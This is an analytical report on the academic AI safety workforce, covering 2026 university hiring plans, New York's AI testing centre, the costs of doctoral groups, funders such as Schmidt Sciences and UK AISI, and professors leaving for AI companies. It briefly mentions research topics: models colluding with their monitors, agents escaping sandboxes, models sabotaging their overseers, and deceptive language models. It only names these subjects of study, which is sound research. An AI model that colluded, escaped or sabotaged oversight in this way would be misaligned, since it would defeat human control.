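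The University of Georgia advertised two assistant professorships, one in AI security and one in system security. The first could equally suit someone who studies how attackers make language models ignore their instructions or someone who uses AI to detect network intruders and has no interest in whether the AI itself is safe. Arizona's advertisement separates these two kinds of work, asking for expertise either in AI-driven cybersecurity or in the trustworthiness, explainability or fairness of AI. An interpretability researcher could reasonably apply under "explainability". The post is in a college of information science, so it is the kind that Wills's method can miss.

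The field named in a professor's job title can still matter after hiring. A professor hired in security will probably teach security and face a tenure review by security experts, who may wonder why the recent papers are about deceptive language models. The professor might publish enough ordinary security research to satisfy them, leaving less time for safety. A position with "safety" in the title would reduce this risk, although the department would still have to find outside reviewers who know the subject.

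### The hiring plans of 2026

Some universities have announced much larger AI hiring plans, even though the total number of advertised posts has fallen. Many of these plans are cluster hires, in which a university fills several posts on one theme across different departments. A cluster hire could suit AI safety because no single department has to give up a post for it. Three plans from 2026 total at least 155 posts.

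UW–Madison opened a new College of Computing and Artificial Intelligence in July 2026 and plans to hire 50 professors for it, many of them shared with other parts of the university. These and the hires from an earlier programme, RISE-AI, will bring the university's new AI-related hires to more than 100. The university expects the college to study trust, fairness, privacy, environmental sustainability and the future of work. The university does not mention safety or alignment, though research on trust could overlap with them.

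When a university hires across AI, applicants may still have to apply to a conventional subfield. Wisconsin's RISE-AI programme covered AI as a whole, but one of its computer science posts on AcademicJobsOnline's *Job Listings* has the code "RISEAI_NLP", where NLP stands for natural language processing. That requirement is no obstacle to the many safety researchers who study language models.

Rice University in Houston plans to hire 75 professors across its disciplines, according to *Rice University Launches Universitywide AI Initiative With 75 Faculty Hires* (2026). The university says it wants to become a global leader in advanced computing and "responsible AI". That term can include both preventing catastrophic misuse and discouraging students from cheating with chatbots, and Rice does not say in the announcement how many of the 75 will work on it.

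WashU, or Washington University in St. Louis, has given more detail. It wants more than 30 new professors over three years, in four areas:

- agentic AI (systems that act on their own), with a focus on governance, society and institutions
- human values, creative practice and AI
- AI-driven imaging science
- AI for science and engineering

The first area is the closest to AI safety, but its description suggests social scientists and lawyers more than people who train and test models. "Human values" is paired with creative practice, which suggests the arts and humanities rather than alignment. Besides its two chairs, the review committee has 11 members. Only two come from the engineering school, and the others work in fields such as law, design, business and public health. A technical safety researcher would need to persuade them that the work matters outside computer science. That may be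 easier than persuading a panel of machine learning specialists that it is rigorous, but competition is strong, with more than 500 applications already.

None of the three plans gives a number of posts for AI safety, so any figure is a guess. If safety's share of the 155 posts matched its share of AI papers, about 2 per cent by ETO's broad count, there would be three safety posts. If WashU instead divided its 30 posts evenly among the four areas and everyone hired in agentic AI worked on safety, it would have seven or eight safety hires, and the three universities would have about ten in total.

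Three to ten new professors, arriving over several years, would be a useful addition to the 50 or so worldwide who work mainly on AI safety, but that is a small number for plans of this size. Universities also do not always carry out their plans. Departments in the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey expected to have 11.5 per cent more assistant professors within a year, although the number had just fallen by 6.6 per cent in the departments it tracks over time.

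The guess could still be too low, because universities can hire safety researchers into posts that aren't reserved for safety, and the subject is probably now popular enough to attract good applicants. Whether they do will depend largely on their other needs. A medical school that wants someone to read scans with AI will not hire even a very good alignment researcher.

### New York's safety research centre

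Universities can also increase safety research by persuading their existing professors to take it up. In a 2023 post, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam predicted that universities' share of safety work would grow. His evidence was one academic there who wanted to design a course that touched on the subject and four others who had started to read about it, none of whom had been hired to do so.

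New York state is trying something similar on a much larger scale. In November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Its researchers will test advanced AI systems independently of the companies that build them. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 New York scientists will contribute, with computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state, universities and private donors.

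The interim directors are Greg Morrisett and Jeannette Wing. Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, and Wing is head of research at Columbia, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (*Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU*, 2026). Wing still had the Columbia title two weeks later, when the university's student newspaper reported her appointment (Keswani, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director*, 2026).

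The 80 researchers probably keep their existing jobs too. Engadget writes that they "will contribute", and ABC Color writes that the centre will bring together experts from across the state. Neither outlet mentions new professorships, nor does CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Some of the 80 may still be new recruits, but a state could hardly hire 80 AI researchers at once without anyone reporting it.

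Most of the more than 80 people New York found are probably new to AI safety. The lists kept by 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute contain only 62 people in the whole US, so the New York group cannot all be established safety professors. Many must come from neighbouring subjects such as security, or be researchers who are not professors.

People from those subjects may be well suited to the work. Morrisett told CBS News that the centre could use formal methods to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification, and a sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Computer scientists developed both long before ChatGPT. An expert on either could contribute to AI safety within months, whereas a department that decided today to hire a safety professor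 would wait more than a year for the person to arrive. The expert may also have tenure, which makes changing subjects less risky.

The drawback is that these professors must take time for the centre from their other work. If each of the 80 spent a tenth of their working week on it, they would add up to eight full-time researchers. If each spent half, they would add up to 40, a very large addition to the estimated 131 full-time equivalents in groups led by academics. None of the reports gives the share of time, and professors with courses to teach and grants to manage are unlikely to have half a week free. They may also change focus again when the funding or the governor changes.

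The centre may later hire people of its own. EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, which reproduces the governor's January 2026 announcement, describes a gift of $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the State University of New York for research facilities. The governor said that the centre would attract AI talent to the state. Paying for professorships at Binghamton would add to the number of people who can supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Mostly paying for the time of professors elsewhere in New York would not, though more of their existing students might end up working on safety.

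## What does a university safety group cost, and who pays for it?

In the US, a group of four doctoral students and a postdoc costs roughly $345,000 to $475,000 a year, not counting the professor's salary. The university usually pays that salary during the teaching year, and grants pay for most of the rest. Charities and governments now offer AI safety grants big enough to run a group of this size, but most last one to three years, while a doctorate takes five or six. A professor who admits a student is usually relying on a later grant that nobody has promised.

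### What one doctoral student costs

The largest item is normally the student's stipend, or pay, which Emory University set at $40,324 for computer science in 2025–26. Full tuition at Emory that year was $73,200, but a professor who supports a student from a grant pays only a small part of it, set at $12,479 for 2026–27. The graduate school covers the rest.

The university also charges overhead, or indirect costs, for things that many projects share, such as buildings, data storage and administrative staff. For the 2027 fiscal year, the provisional rate on most federal grants for on-campus research at MIT is 62 per cent, according to MIT's *Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates*. MIT adds 62 cents to each dollar of eligible spending, so overhead makes up at most about 38 per cent of a grant. MIT does not charge overhead on tuition, fellowships or major equipment.

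The table below combines Emory's stipend and tuition with MIT's overhead rate and an assumed $7,500 a year for travel, equipment and computing. The last column shows the cost of the same student on a grant from a foundation that limits overhead to 10 per cent of all direct costs.

| Yearly cost of one doctoral student | Federal grant, 62% overhead | Foundation grant, 10% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $40,324 | $40,324 |
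| Tuition charged to the grant | $12,479 | $12,479 |
| Travel, equipment and computing (assumed) | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Overhead | $29,651 | $6,030 |
| Total | $89,954 | $66,333 |
| Student-years from $500,000 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

A student costs about $90,000 a year on a federal grant, so $500,000 pays for five and a half student-years, or roughly one doctorate. The same sum from a foundation pays for two more student-years, but the university then has to find the missing $23,600 per student each year elsewhere. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because the overhead rate is an average for the whole campus, and a student with a laptop needs less overhead than one in a chemistry laboratory.

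No university charges exactly this combination, but published budgets are similar. Before overhead, the student in the table costs about $60,300. The engineering school at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tells professors to budget $50,588 for a $30,000 stipend plus tuition and health insurance (UAB, *Proposal Budget Resources*, 2026). The medical school at Oregon Health & Science University puts the cost at $57,678, including $8,443 for health insurance (OHSU, 2026). The table leaves out health insurance, which at OHSU's price would add almost $14,000 a year with federal overhead.

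Stipends also rise during a doctorate. Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* says professors in its College of Sciences should budget $37,500 for 2026–27 and $45,500 for 2031–32. A professor who budgeted all six years at the first year's rate would be $23,500 short.

### Postdocs, start-up money and computing

At UAB, an engineering postdoc earns at least $56,400, and benefits bring the minimum cost to $71,233. Overhead raises that to about $78,000 on a foundation grant or $115,000 on a federal one. Adding four students gives the range of $345,000 to $475,000. A good machine learning postdoc may well cost more, since companies pay far better. Many US professors also need grants to pay them over the summer, because their university salary covers only nine months.

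A new professor has none of these grants yet and pays for the group from the university's start-up package. Universities seldom publish the size of these packages. Supporting two students for the first three years would cost about $360,000 at the rates in the table, assuming the university charges no overhead on its own money. A package of that size would give the professor three years to win a first large grant, and some of the funders described below accept fewer than one applicant in ten.

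Computing is the hardest cost to predict because it depends on the experiments. Overhead rules also affect whether a group rents computing or buys servers. At a 62 per cent overhead rate, $100,000 of rented cloud computing costs the grant $162,000 unless the university makes an exception, while $100,000 of servers costs $100,000 if they count as major equipment. But the servers need maintenance and will be out of date within a few years. Several funders avoid the problem by giving computing time directly, which helps with one of the main limits on university research.

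### Private funders

Schmidt Sciences, a charity that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, ran one of the largest recent funding competitions. Its 2026 interpretability call offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, including overhead of at most 10 per cent. A three-year project at the top of that range could support five students. The call covered only work on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models, and the resulting tools had to beat methods that do not look inside the model. Schmidt Sciences described the call as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment.

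A second call, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million, also for one to three years. For the larger grants, Schmidt Sciences gave priority to projects that were a primary focus of the lead investigator, which is sensible because so many professors affiliated with the field do most of their research on something else. Both calls offered either money for computing or time on the charity's own machines. A third call covered the risks of many AI agents interacting. Its funders included Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists a maximum grant of $1 million over one or two years.

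Shared grants can leave each group with much less. Schmidt Sciences gave $500,000 for AI safety research to three Ohio State University professors, Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin, according to *Event Recap* (2026), from the university's data institute, TDAI. Split equally, the grant would pay for one student per professor for two and a half years. A colleague, Sachin Kumar, got $92,364, enough to fund one student for about 17 months.

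Ohio State professors have also received more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for work on subjects such as language models that collude with the systems monitoring them. Coefficient Giving sometimes funds the same professor more than once. It supported Percy Liang's research in 2017, and in 2021, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it recommended $1.5 million over three years for his group at Stanford, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*. One stated aim of the 2021 grant was to train younger researchers. At $500,000 a year, that grant would more than cover the example group's costs.

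Coefficient Giving's 2026 open call for field-building projects is less suitable for running a group. UCSC's *Open call* (2026) reports that the money has historically gone to training programmes, events and similar projects, with an average grant of about $300,000 and most decisions made within three months. Open Philanthropy also offered mid-career academics roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to develop a course on alignment or a related subject. They could use the money for a teaching buyout, which pays the university to release a professor from other classes. This offer, too, limited university overhead to 10 per cent.

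The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships support doctoral students and postdocs. A fellowship can save a professor much more than the student's stipend. At Emory, for example, a professor pays no tuition for a student on an outside fellowship. Fellowships are therefore especially useful to a new professor who has time to supervise but no large grant.

AI companies pay for some university research too. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and charities set up in late 2023, has more than $10 million, and its recipients include groups at the universities of Illinois and Toronto, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A shared fund should give each company less influence over a project than direct sponsorship would. Professors whose job includes finding faults in these companies' products may still not want to depend on the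 companies to renew their grants.

### Public programmes

The longest grants came from the US National Science Foundation. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on projects of up to $800,000 for three years or up to $1.5 million for four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF set no special limit on overhead, so at MIT's rate the largest grant would support about four students for the full four years. In June 2024 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total, according to Cooper (2024). The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

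A newer US federal programme, NSF's *AI Forge*, is a joint effort with the military research agency DARPA to fund university work on interpretability, control and robustness for national security. The robustness funding would suit researchers who work on defending AI systems against attackers, which the earlier programme excluded. DARPA expected projects to receive $750,000 to $3 million and last no more than a year, according to Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026). That could pay for experienced postdocs and engineers, but a professor could hardly admit a doctoral student with only a year of funding.

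Britain's Alignment Project made larger grants than most public programmes, but it has stopped taking applications. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million and later raised £12 million more, including from other governments, charities and companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The first round drew over 800 applications and funded 60, about one in 13, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000 each. In February 2026 the institute said a second round would open that summer, but its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

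The institute also set up a smaller Challenge Fund in 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It normally pays monthly in arrears, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, so the university has to pay wages first and claim the money back. This is a nuisance for a large university and could be an obstacle for a small one.

Canada spreads its money more thinly. Most of it goes through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs a programme for the government's Canadian AI Safety Institute. The first ten grants were $100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). CIFAR then gave $700,000 each to two networks, one on bias against dialects and one on AI-generated material in court (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). In February 2026 it added four alignment projects, at $165,000 for a year with a possible second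 year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March it awarded a total of just over $1 million to eight projects in the social sciences and humanities (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*).

Together, the grants fund 24 projects with a little over four million Canadian dollars. Small grants can bring new people into the subject, such as Yonatan Kahn, a Toronto professor who plans to use simulated physics data to study how AI systems learn. They do not pay for a doctorate unless a professor combines several. Zhijing Jin at Toronto has done something like this, leading one of the February projects and working on one of the March ones, but each extra grant requires another application and another report.

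### Cuts to public research money

Cuts in 2025 and 2026 have also reduced how much of their own money universities put into doctoral training. MIT, for example, subsidises tuition for students who work as research assistants, so that their professors' grants do not have to cover the full cost. MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026) explains that the central budget used to provide most of this subsidy, but that from the 2026 fiscal year each school has received a fixed sum, 4 per cent lower than the year before, and has to help cover the rest. MIT attributed the change to lower federal research funding and a higher tax on its investment returns. The tax rate rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent, according to *Re: MIT's financial records contradict its claims of austerity* (2026), a letter in the student newspaper, The Tech.

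MIT said professors would not have to contribute more, so the change should not raise the cost of a student to a grant. It will affect departments first, and they may admit fewer students. Few universities are rich enough to owe the 8 per cent tax, but many depend on federal overhead payments. Tighter budgets are one plausible reason for the 2025 fall in new computer science doctoral enrolments, though the figures do not distinguish the effect of budgets from that of weaker demand.

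A fall in federal payments can affect even a safety group funded by foundation grants. Those grants leave the university to cover up to $94,000 a year in overhead for four students, and the university then has less money to cover it. A department could reasonably start to prefer professors who bring in federal money. The government is still willing to pay for some safety research through AI Forge, but a professor who wants that money has to accept a military funder and a very short grant.

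### Should donors endow chairs?

One way to avoid short grants is to endow a chair, a professorship that a university funds from the income on a large donation. If a donor gives $5 million and the university spends 4.5 per cent of it a year, the resulting $225,000 would cover a professor's salary and perhaps part of a student's funding. Spent directly on students at the foundation rate, the same $5 million would buy about 75 student-years, or about 13 doctorates. A professor could supervise more than 13 students over a thirty-year career, but other funders would have to pay for them.

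A commenter addressed as Steven raised a more basic objection in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suspected that a university would spend the money for a safety chair on whatever its professors would have done anyway, and add "AGI safety" to press releases and CVs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.) He preferred grants for particular projects, because a donor can judge each one on its merits and compare it with projects outside universities.

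If a university gives a donor-funded chair to somebody it already employs, the donation replaces salary money that the university can then spend on anything. Even a newly hired professor can change subject after getting tenure, and the donor can do little about it.

The best reply is that donors can prevent the first problem by requiring an additional post, an open search with safety researchers among the outside reviewers, and a successor in the same field. The last requirement matters because project grants do nothing to keep a subject at a university when its professor leaves. A chair with that requirement would have obliged New York University, for example, to look for a successor to Samuel Bowman. A permanent post would also have survived the end of NSF's programme and the disappearance of Britain's second round.

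A proper test would need a safety chair that has already passed from one holder to the next, and the subject is probably too young to have one. Chairs in other subjects provide some indirect evidence. Two of the economists in the British programme, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, hold named chairs in economics and took a project grant to work on alignment. In Canada, three of the four researchers who lead the February projects hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are for AI in general. These researchers were able to move towards safety when money was available, so the holder of a safety chair could probably move away from it. However, they chose to apply, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how most chair holders behave.

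If a department already employs a safety professor, a donor would probably do better to pay for that professor's students, ideally for five or six years at a time. Funding a chair makes more sense at a strong department where nobody works on safety, provided that the post is additional and the donor also pays for the first few students.

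## How many researchers move between universities and AI companies?

In 2021, about 3.4 per cent of AI researchers at US universities left for employers outside higher education. The rate was 6.6 per cent for those under 40 and 1.1 per cent for older researchers. Nobody has measured the rate for AI safety professors, but at least three of the 57 university researchers on 80,000 Hours' list of supervisors have gone to AI companies since 2022, or a little over 1 per cent a year. The real figure is probably higher, because nobody has checked where all the others now work, and more professors seem to have left in 2026 than in earlier years.

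### What employment records show

The best evidence comes from US employment records. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed about 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. It used names, places and employers to match people who had published academic papers to confidential Census Bureau data on jobs and pay. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published most often in AI or a closely related subject, such as computer vision. The paper comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, and has not yet gone through peer review.

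By 2019, 68 per cent of these researchers worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. The number of AI researchers at universities still roughly tripled, from 3,800 at the start of the period to 12,000 around 2020, but the number in industry rose more than sixfold.

Earlier studies mostly relied on publication records, which miss moves by people who stop publishing when they leave academia. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), for example, classified only 8 per cent of 60,701 AI researchers as having moved from universities to industry, and about 90 per cent as never having left academia. Payroll records avoid this problem because they include people whether or not they publish.

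The 68 per cent figure still needs some care because the study defines both industry and academia broadly. Industry means any employer other than a university, college or training school, so a data scientist at a hospital and a researcher at a safety non-profit both count as working in industry. Academia includes anyone on a university's payroll who has published a paper, which covers many doctoral students. A student who publishes a paper, graduates and joins Google therefore counts as leaving academia, as does a professor on leave who now earns more from a company than from the university.

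The table shows the share of AI researchers who left universities each year.

| Age | Start of the data | About 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 40 and over | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| All ages | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The chance of leaving roughly doubled in both age groups. With 12,000 AI researchers at US universities, a rate of 3.4 per cent means at most about 400 departures a year. Most of those people were not professors. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups. That is about 14 a year, compared with the roughly 180 departures of all kinds a year that the NBER figures imply for around 2010. The two studies define AI differently, but the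 comparison suggests that professors made up fewer than one in ten of those who left.

Neither age group's rate fits AI safety professors well. The rate for older researchers includes fewer students, but many safety professors are early in their careers. For the 50 or so professors who work mainly on safety, the older group's rate would mean one departure every two years, and the younger group's rate would mean about three a year. The actual rate in 2021 was probably in between. Even one departure a year would matter, because the three big hiring plans of 2026 may add only three to ten safety professors over several years.

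The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they miss the current wave of hiring, but they show where people were going just before it. After 2017, the share of young researchers leaving each year for large, established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the share leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. Akcigit and colleagues link the change to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The transformer favours firms with a lot of data and computing power. Part of the rise may instead reflect Google's age, because the study counts a firm as established once it is 20 years old, and Google turned 20 in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are still too young to be counted as established.

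Success in research also makes people more likely to leave. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer science researchers and found that papers at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. To separate the effect of a paper from its author's ability, the study compared people whose papers were accepted by a leading conference with similar people whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. Among women who were students or postdocs, however, a publication raised the chance of getting a tenure-track post. The overall finding suggests that a department hiring a safety researcher will face competition from companies for candidates with the publications its search committee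 wants.

### Pay and publications after leaving

Akcigit and colleagues estimated what researchers gain by leaving a university for industry by comparing them with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. This is better than comparing them with researchers who stayed put, because changing jobs usually brings a rise anyway. Three years after the move, those who went to industry had gained 63 per cent more in pay than those who changed universities. For scientists in all fields, the figure was 23 per cent.

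A professor would probably not gain exactly that much. Before they moved, the researchers who went to industry typically earned about 37 per cent less than those who changed universities, and they wrote about two papers a year, compared with more than three. Many of them were therefore probably students or postdocs, whose pay is low to begin with.

The difference is much larger at the top. In 2021, the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while the best-paid 1 per cent at universities earned at least $392,000. In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. The 2021 gap of about $1.5 million would pay for four doctoral students and a postdoc for at least three years. The industry figure excludes unexercised share options, which can be worth a great deal at a fast-growing company.

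Companies can also easily outbid universities for researchers in other subjects. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) gives median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000 for US professors of philosophy, political science and economics. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much.

In the NBER data, researchers who left universities for industry wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year than the comparison group and obtained 530 per cent more patents. The percentage rise in patents is so large because they had started with about one patent every 17 years. In absolute terms, each wrote roughly 1.4 fewer papers a year and obtained one extra patent every three years. These results cover only people who stayed out of universities for at least four years, so they may not apply to a professor who goes to a company for a year or two and comes back. Miserocchi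 and colleagues put the total loss from moves to top firms at about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

The loss to AI safety may be smaller. Companies have become more secretive about their research, but what they still publish tends to be about safety rather than what their best models can do, according to *Intelligenza artificiale* (De Agostini, 2026), an Italian summary of an article in The Atlantic. A safety researcher at a company might therefore publish more than a colleague who trains its models.

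Companies can still block papers they dislike. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, said former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the firms. Policy papers are also more likely than technical ones to embarrass an employer.

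### The professors who left in 2026

In July 2026 The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. De Agostini says this is probably an undercount. Anthropic's recent hires included an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland, a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley.

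The technology news site The Information published a shorter list in the same month, of professors who had joined leading AI companies that year. A Chinese summary by 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, gives four names:

- Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, who joined Meta's superintelligence group in July
- Bo Li, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who also joined Meta in July
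- Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic in July and is probably the Maryland physicist on The Atlantic's list
- Rahul Jain, of the University of Southern California, who went to Google DeepMind in March on sabbatical

Neither list gives a rate. The 80 professors moved over several years and from many subjects, and nobody has worked out how many others had the chance to go. The departments in the Computing Research Association's survey filled 303 assistant professor posts in 2025. Even if all 80 had left computer science departments in a single year, new hires would have outnumbered them almost four to one. But this comparison understates the loss, because companies mostly want people with an established reputation, and a new assistant professor takes years to replace someone like that.

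Several of the people who left do research on AI safety or related topics. Koyejo and Li have both published on how trustworthy language models are. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, joined Meta in June, according to a headline on the site that carried 张's article. De Agostini also says that Meta hired at least three computer science professors within a few weeks, which fits these three names. Song is on the supervisor list and passed the strictest check of whether someone works mainly on safety. If she no longer admits students, the number of usable supervisors falls from 55 to 54, and the number who passed that check falls from 21 to 20.

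Samuel Bowman left New York University for Anthropic, and Anca Dragan left Berkeley for Google DeepMind. Dragan said at the time that she needed the data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). By early 2024 she was running DeepMind's safety and alignment work, so she was still leading researchers in the field, but Berkeley had lost the time she gave its students.

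In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in mathematics and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Tiku reports that he is on leave from Toronto. His move adds a researcher to AI safety without taking a safety professor away from a university, because he was working on mathematics. Google DeepMind has similarly hired two philosophy professors who write about AI, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin. Companies are therefore hiring safety researchers from a wider range of departments than those that employ safety professors, so a count of moves to company safety teams would exaggerate how many safety professors universities have lost.

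Hashim worries more about losing critics. He writes that any outside expert who takes advanced AI seriously enough to criticise it well now seems likely to end up working for an AI company. A professor who joins one can argue for safer decisions from the inside, but cannot easily tell a newspaper or a legislature that the company made a bad decision.

### Returns and split posts

Some professors return to their universities after working at an AI company. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took an extended leave at Anthropic around 2024 and led a team that tested whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. He then returned to Toronto. In January 2025 he, Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and others published a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI without any system rebelling. It is hard to say how much his time at Anthropic contributed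 to the paper, but it gave him first-hand experience of how a company tests its models, which most professors lack.

Universities also gain safety professors who have chosen not to work for companies. Stephen Casper, who did his doctorate in Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School. In May 2026 he wrote on social media that he would never work for a Big Tech company. Counts of professors leaving or returning don't include moves like his, which also affect how many safety researchers universities have.

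Other professors hold two positions at once. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was joining its board. He later became chair of the board committee that can delay the release of a model over safety concerns. A board seat takes far less time than a research job, so he could continue as a professor. It also gave him unusual authority over OpenAI for someone who doesn't work there, but it is reasonable to ask how freely he could criticise the company in public.

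Paid second jobs have become slightly more common among AI academics. In the NBER data, 11.5 per cent of them had another job outside higher education in 2017–2021, up from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016. These jobs brought in 7.6 per cent of their earnings, up from 6.3 per cent. The true figures are higher, since the data leave out most consulting. Second jobs hardly became more common among scientists in general.

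In earlier deals, universities often kept part of the professor's time and received some money. *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원*, by 이, describes three of them. When Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013, it gave his research group at Toronto $600,000, and Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. A year later, DeepMind hired the seven founders of two Oxford start-ups. Three of them were professors who kept joint posts at the university, and DeepMind gave Oxford several million dollars for research. After Apple bought Carlos Guestrin's company in 2016, the University of Washington received a $1 million endowment for a professorship in his name.

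These payments were small compared with what the universities gave up. A $1 million endowment produces about $45,000 a year at a typical spending rate, which would not cover one doctoral student. The joint posts were probably worth more, because a professor who spends two days a week at a university can keep supervising students, though perhaps fewer than before.

Professors disagree about whether AI companies still let academics keep part-time university posts. Before ChatGPT, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let established academics do so, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some professors told Fortune nothing had changed. Another, Bari at New York University, said intense competition for talent had made joint posts rarer. The moves of 2026 fit either view, since many of the professors are on leave. Their university jobs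 stay open, but they don't have to teach or supervise anyone in the meantime.

### Professors who founded non-profits

A professor who wants more engineers and computing power can also start a new organisation. In 2024, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying how AI systems behave. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI systems that help people understand the world but don't pursue goals of their own.

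Both founders kept their university affiliations, so a list of professors would still include them. But if Steinhardt's non-profit paid him more than Berkeley did, the NBER method, which uses employment records, would count him as having left for industry. Bengio would not appear in those records because he works in Canada.

A non-profit can pay engineers more than a university pay scale allows, and it can publish results that a company might prefer to keep private. But a professor who founds one has to raise money for a second organisation and spend time running it that would otherwise go to students. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on who works there. The non-profit may train doctoral students better than the university could if it gives them more computing power and engineers to work with, but if it mostly hires people who already have doctorates, it competes with universities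 for the same small group.

### What happens to the students left behind

A professor who leaves usually has students partway through their doctorates. Some follow the professor to the company, as Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever followed Hinton to Google in 2013. Others keep the same adviser remotely or find a new one. Finding a new adviser is much easier at Berkeley, which has several safety professors, than in a department whose only safety professor has left.

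The 2026 departures have left some students uncertain about their supervision. Before Koyejo left for Meta, one of his doctoral students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. When 张 wrote about the move, it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave. De Agostini reports that The Atlantic found universities had cancelled courses because nobody was left to teach them, and that students had fewer chances to work with leading researchers.

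The best evidence on how professors' departures affect students comes from Gofman and Jin, who found that students at universities that had lost AI professors went on to found fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professor had tenure or worked at a top university. Gofman and Jin thought the most likely reason was that the students had learned less about AI. The remaining staff apparently could not make up for the loss, even though AI has many more professors than AI safety does.

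Professors leaving may affect the supply of research leads differently from the number of start-ups. Some students who would have founded companies may have become researchers instead, which would make the effect on research smaller or even positive. But students who learn less about AI are also likely to be weaker researchers, and doctoral students depend on one professor far more than undergraduates do, so the effect on safety students could be larger than the effect on start-ups. No study seems to have followed safety students after their adviser left. One could start with the former members of Bowman's group, which closed in 2024, because they should by now have finished, moved or given up.

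The timing of a professor's move also affects students. A professor who gives a year's notice before taking leave can stop admitting new students and help existing ones finish. If the professor instead announces a new job in July, after students have accepted places for the autumn, some may arrive to find no suitable adviser in the department. Koyejo and Li both moved in July.

Students can benefit when their adviser leaves for an AI company. A student whose former adviser works at Anthropic or Google DeepMind may find it easier to get an internship, a reference or a job there. This helps the student's career more than it helps the university, and it most helps students who were already close to finishing their degrees.

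### Will the professors on leave return?

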